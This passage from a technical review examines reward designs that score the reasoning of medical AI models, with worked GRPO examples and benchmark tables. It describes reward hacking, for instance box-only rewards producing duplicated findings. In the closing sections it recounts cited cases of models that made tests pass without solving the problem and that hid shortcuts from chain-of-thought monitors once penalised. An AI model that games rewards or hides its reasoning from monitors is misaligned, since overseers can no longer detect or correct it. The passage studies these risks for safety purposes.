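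The second weak point is that the judge can count a step as valid just because it names the right answer, so the model can earn points during training without improving its reasoning. The judge's instructions reject pure repetition, but a model can name the likely diagnosis in several differently worded sentences. Even "An effusion is less likely than air around the lung" names the right answer while arguing against it, and could get a positive advantage in a trace that ends in A.

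### Facts that can be checked separately

A program can also break the reasoning into small facts and check each one. *CheXPO-v2* (Liang, An and colleagues, 2025) does this for chest X-rays. One model finds medical terms in the reasoning, such as diseases, body parts and devices. Another links them with the relations "located at", "suggestive of" and "modify". The sentence "The blurred lower right corner suggests fluid" might become the facts (blurring, located at, lower right corner) and (blurring, suggestive of, fluid).

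The program does the same for a reference rationale and computes the overlap between the two sets, known as the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{items in both sets}}{\text{items in at least one set}}$$

The reward is one point for the right answer, plus half the overlap in terms and half the overlap in relations. If the reference contains the two facts about the blurring and the trace includes both but adds a third about an enlarged heart, the overlap in relations falls from 1 to 2/3. This penalises invented findings, which a checklist misses when no item covers them, but a true finding that is missing from the reference would lower the overlap just as much. None of the three relations expresses negation, so the program could treat "no effusion" the same as "effusion" unless it picks up "no" as a modifying term.

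Liang and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from written rationales and trained it with GRPO on 1,000 examples. GPT-4o then compared each trace with its reference. The first two columns of the table show shares of all answers.

| Reward | Right answer | Right answer with fully correct reasoning | Fully correct reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 75.2% | 44.0% | 59% |
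| Answer only | 80.5% | 41.5% | 52% |
| Facts only | 77.8% | 47.0% | 60% |
| Answer and facts | 82.8% | 48.7% | 59% |

With the answer-only reward, accuracy rose but fully correct reasoning became rarer, much as Jia and colleagues found outside medicine. Adding the fact reward improved both. However, the proportion of right answers with fully correct reasoning only returned to its level before GRPO, so the fact reward mostly prevented the decline that the answer-only reward caused.

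The percentages are consistent with a test of 600 questions. If that was the size, the combined reward produced 43 more correct answers with fully correct reasoning than the answer-only reward did. The measure is not independent, because GPT-4o also wrote the references, using the radiology report and the correct answer. The combined reward only slightly improved the agreement between the facts in the traces and the references, with an F1 score of 0.450 compared with 0.437 for the answer-only reward.

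When the reward was precision, the share of stated facts that match the reference, precision rose from 0.503 to 0.540, but the share of reference facts that the model mentioned fell from 0.410 to 0.399. A model can avoid wrong statements by saying less, even about findings that matter.

### Boxes and regional findings

The trace can also contain claims about where things are in the image. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to list regions of the chest, such as the right lower lung, before writing a chest X-ray report. For each region, the model gives the coordinates of a box around it and a short description of what is visible there. The Chest ImaGenome dataset supplies reference boxes and descriptions.

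The program runs three checks in order:

1. It checks the format. An output without the required markers and boxes earns nothing.
2. It measures how well each box matches the reference box, using intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A missing region scores zero.
3. It compares the description with the reference, but only if the IoU for that region is above 0.25. RadGraph, a program that extracts findings and their relations from radiology text, supplies the score.

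The reward is therefore

$$R = R_{\text{spatial}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{IoU} > 0.25]\,R_{\text{factual}}$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model describes the fluid well enough for a factual score of 0.6. If its box has an IoU of 0.4, the region contributes 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. If the IoU is only 0.2, it contributes 0.2, however good the description.

The final output is a report rather than a diagnosis, so the equivalent of an answer-only reward scores only the report. The table gives RadGraph-F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well the reports matched the radiologists' findings.

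| Training | RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|
| SFT with regional findings, before GRPO | 20.4 |
| GRPO, rewarding only the report | 21.0 |
| GRPO, rewarding only the reasoning | 23.2 |
| GRPO, rewarding both | 27.9 |

Rewarding the reasoning improved the reports more than rewarding the reports themselves. But RadGraph was used to calculate both the test score and part of the reward, and the differences were much smaller on measures of wording. ROUGE-L, for example, was 26.2 with the report reward, 25.5 with the reasoning reward and 26.8 with both.

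Training with only one of the rewards led to two forms of reward hacking. A model trained with only the spatial reward drew good boxes but wrote identical findings for different regions, while one trained with only the factual reward attached correct findings to the wrong regions. In a smaller experiment, RadGraph-F1 was 21.18 with neither reward, 20.27 with only the factual reward, and 23.73 with the combined reward.

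Readers can check the boxes, but the boxes are weaker evidence of visual grounding than they appear. They mark parts of normal anatomy, which sit in roughly the same place in most frontal chest X-rays, so a model could earn part of the spatial reward by learning typical positions. A correct box also does not show that the description beside it came from that part of the image. Researchers could test this by altering the image inside the box and checking whether the finding changes. Musinguzi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still exploit flaws in the reward instead of learning to understand the image.

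### Several clinical objectives at once

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, set out to reward accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness together. Their three-billion-parameter model answers text-only medical questions, and its reward is

$$r = 10\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

The reasoning term gives 1 point if the output has separate sections for a first intuition, an analysis and a conclusion, and another 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency term discourages irrelevant text, such as passages in another language. These terms require no judge or expert examples, but no term depends on whether a medical statement is true, so a conclusion that refers back to an invented laboratory result earns the same bonus as one that refers to a real result.

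When every output in a group has the right answer, the layout points alone can determine what the model learns, despite the large weight on accuracy. Suppose five outputs all have the right answer and earn every other point, but only three refer back to the analysis. Their rewards are 12, 12, 12, 11.5 and 11.5, so the first three get an advantage of +0.82 and the other two −1.22.

The table compares this reward with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the answer and the format. Neither version had SFT beforehand. Language models counted the unsupported or invented claims.

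| Test | Measure | Untrained | Ordinary GRPO | Clinical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Accuracy | 41.95% | 50.35% | 52.41% |
| MedQA | Invented claims per answer | 0.69 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| MedMCQA | Accuracy | 46.78% | 49.87% | 55.13% |
| MedMCQA | Invented claims per answer | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | Accuracy | 10.51% | 12.64% | 14.88% |
| MedXpertQA | Invented claims per answer | 0.69 | 1.13 | 1.05 |

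The clinical reward gave higher accuracy and fewer invented claims than ordinary GRPO on all three tests, but more invented claims than the untrained model. It also raised the number of accurate, relevant medical claims per MedQA answer from 6.85 with ordinary GRPO to 9.28. This measure, which Gu and colleagues call faithfulness, is closer to soundness because it doesn't show whether the claims led to the answer. Longer answers also tend to contain more claims, and the clinical reward produced longer answers than ordinary GRPO.

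### How reliable are the graders?

A process reward is only as reliable as the grader that scores the reasoning steps. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on 6,500 text-only medical questions. Each question has a correct chain of reasoning and a copy into which language models inserted errors of 14 kinds. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. On a subset of 5,763 steps, two physicians working independently agreed on 84.7% of the labels (kappa 0.69), so even experts sometimes disagreed about which steps were wrong.

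The main score weighs the detection of erroneous steps equally with the recognition of correct ones:

$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{erroneous}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{correct}}$$

Each F1 score falls if the grader misses steps of that kind or wrongly applies the label to others. The two figures marked "about" in the table are estimates based on the other scores and the share of steps that are wrong, which is roughly a third.

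| Grader | PRMScore | Erroneous steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 79.0% | about 75% |
| Med-PRM, a published medical grader | 56.1% | 83.8% | about 40% |
| QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model | 39.0% | 85.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar examples | 86.6% | 75.7% | 95.2% |

Zheng and colleagues prompted 20 general and medical models to act as graders. GPT-5.4 scored best, but it missed about a fifth of the erroneous steps and rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. If a five-step trace ends in a wrong answer, wrongly rejecting its first step would turn an advantage of +1 into −2.72 under MRPO's formula.

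The trained grader did better, but it was worse at catching omissions than altered numbers. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers, 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites, such as a test that should come before a conclusion. Any method that marks sentences one by one will have difficulty penalising an omission, because there is no sentence to mark. Training could therefore make a model better at avoiding wrong numbers while it continues to leave out safety checks.

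One of the altered chains shows why grading the reasoning matters even when the answer is right. It includes an invented blood test result for a tumour marker, uses it in later steps, and still reaches the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma. An answer-only reward would give this chain full marks, and MRPO would not apply its step penalties.

Zheng and colleagues also used the trained grader to choose among 64 attempts at each question. Taking the highest-scoring attempt gave lower accuracy than a majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by score instead raised accuracy in all six, by 0.24 to 1.10 points. A grader's scores can therefore be informative on average even when the trace it scores highest is a poor choice. This is a concern for reinforcement learning, which keeps pushing the model towards whatever the grader scores highest.

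Training with a poor grader can be worse than not training. In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 26.83% before training to 23.59% after GRPO with Med-PRM as the judge, and to 24.34% after MRPO with the same judge. Med-PRM doesn't receive the image, so it can't check the trace's description of it. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, which also relied on weak judges, the reward that scored single traces lost most of the accuracy gain.

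*MedPRMBench* is text-only, so its scores don't measure how well a grader would notice that a trace describes an enlarged heart when the X-ray shows a normal one. It also uses inserted errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

### The case against scoring the trace

Even with better graders, scoring a trace teaches the model to write what scores well, which can make the trace less informative about how the model reached its answer.

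"Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in open discussion therefore did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

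Researchers had already warned of this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAI reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading the trace. Penalising such traces stopped some of the cheating, but most of it continued without the model stating its intention. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable traces a fragile opportunity for oversight and urged developers to consider how training choices affect that opportunity.

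The same thing can happen in GRPO without any intention to deceive. Suppose six outputs for the breathless patient all choose B. A judge that reads only the text gives each output 1 point unless its trace mentions taking a shortcut, in which case the output gets 0.

| How the model chose B | What the trace says | Outputs | Advantage, answer only | Advantage, with trace penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
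| It used the blurred corner | "The lower right corner is blurred." | 2 | 0 | +0.71 |
| It chose the most common answer | "Effusion is the usual answer." | 2 | 0 | −1.41 |
| It chose the most common answer | "The lower right corner is blurred." | 2 | 0 | +0.71 |

The penalty reinforces the hidden shortcut as strongly as it reinforces use of the image. A better judge wouldn't help, because the traces in the first and third rows are identical and both are true. Positive rewards have the same limitation. For example, a bonus for mentioning the blurred corner would produce the same advantages, even though its criterion doesn't involve shortcuts.

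### An explanation for clinicians or evidence about the model

How much this objection matters depends on what the trace is for. A doctor may want an explanation with true findings and a sound argument, which can be useful even if the model reached the diagnosis another way. A developer looking for hidden shortcuts wants evidence of how the model works, including any guesses and bad reasons. A process reward can make the trace more useful to the doctor but less useful to the developer. In the example above, the developer learns the most from the line "Effusion is the usual answer", which is useless to the doctor as an explanation.

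In many medical VLMs, the traces may already provide little evidence of how the model reached its answer, so scoring them may not make them much less informative. The traces are short, and many of these models have already learned from example rationales what an explanation should look like. An answer-only reward doesn't guarantee faithful traces either. The Google and OpenAI results come from training general-purpose models with penalties, so the effect may not be the same size when a small radiology model is rewarded for accurate findings. Scoring the traces would be riskier if hospitals or regulators relied on them to detect shortcuts.

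One way to serve both purposes is to separate the reasoning from the explanation. The model writes its reasoning, gives its answer and then writes an explanation for the clinician. The developer scores the answer and the explanation but not the reasoning. Standard GRPO applies a single advantage to the whole output, so the explanation's score would also affect the reasoning. To prevent this, the developer would have to compute one advantage from the answer's score and apply it to the reasoning and answer tokens, then compute another from the explanation's score and apply it to the explanation tokens.

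The model writes the explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer, and doctors would need to know this. They could still check the explanation against the scan, as they might check a colleague's written justification. The separation between the explanation and the reasoning may also be incomplete, because the same network writes both. If it learns to leave bad reasons out of the explanation, it could start leaving them out of the reasoning too.

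Another option is to score only facts that a program can check against independent data, such as the position of a finding or a value in the patient's record. Musinguzi and colleagues' list of regions comes close to this. It appears where the reasoning would normally be, but it works more like a set of smaller answers, each with its own answer key. A developer could require such a list in the output and leave any free-form reasoning unscored. The reward should then not depend on tone, confidence or whether the model admits to guessing, because penalising an admission teaches the model to omit it.

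Even true and well-placed findings may not influence the diagnosis. The rewards for causal importance that Yu and colleagues tried on puzzles address this problem more directly. To learn whether a process reward increases the influence of the stated findings on a medical model's answers, developers would need to run the editing and image-replacement tests before and after training.
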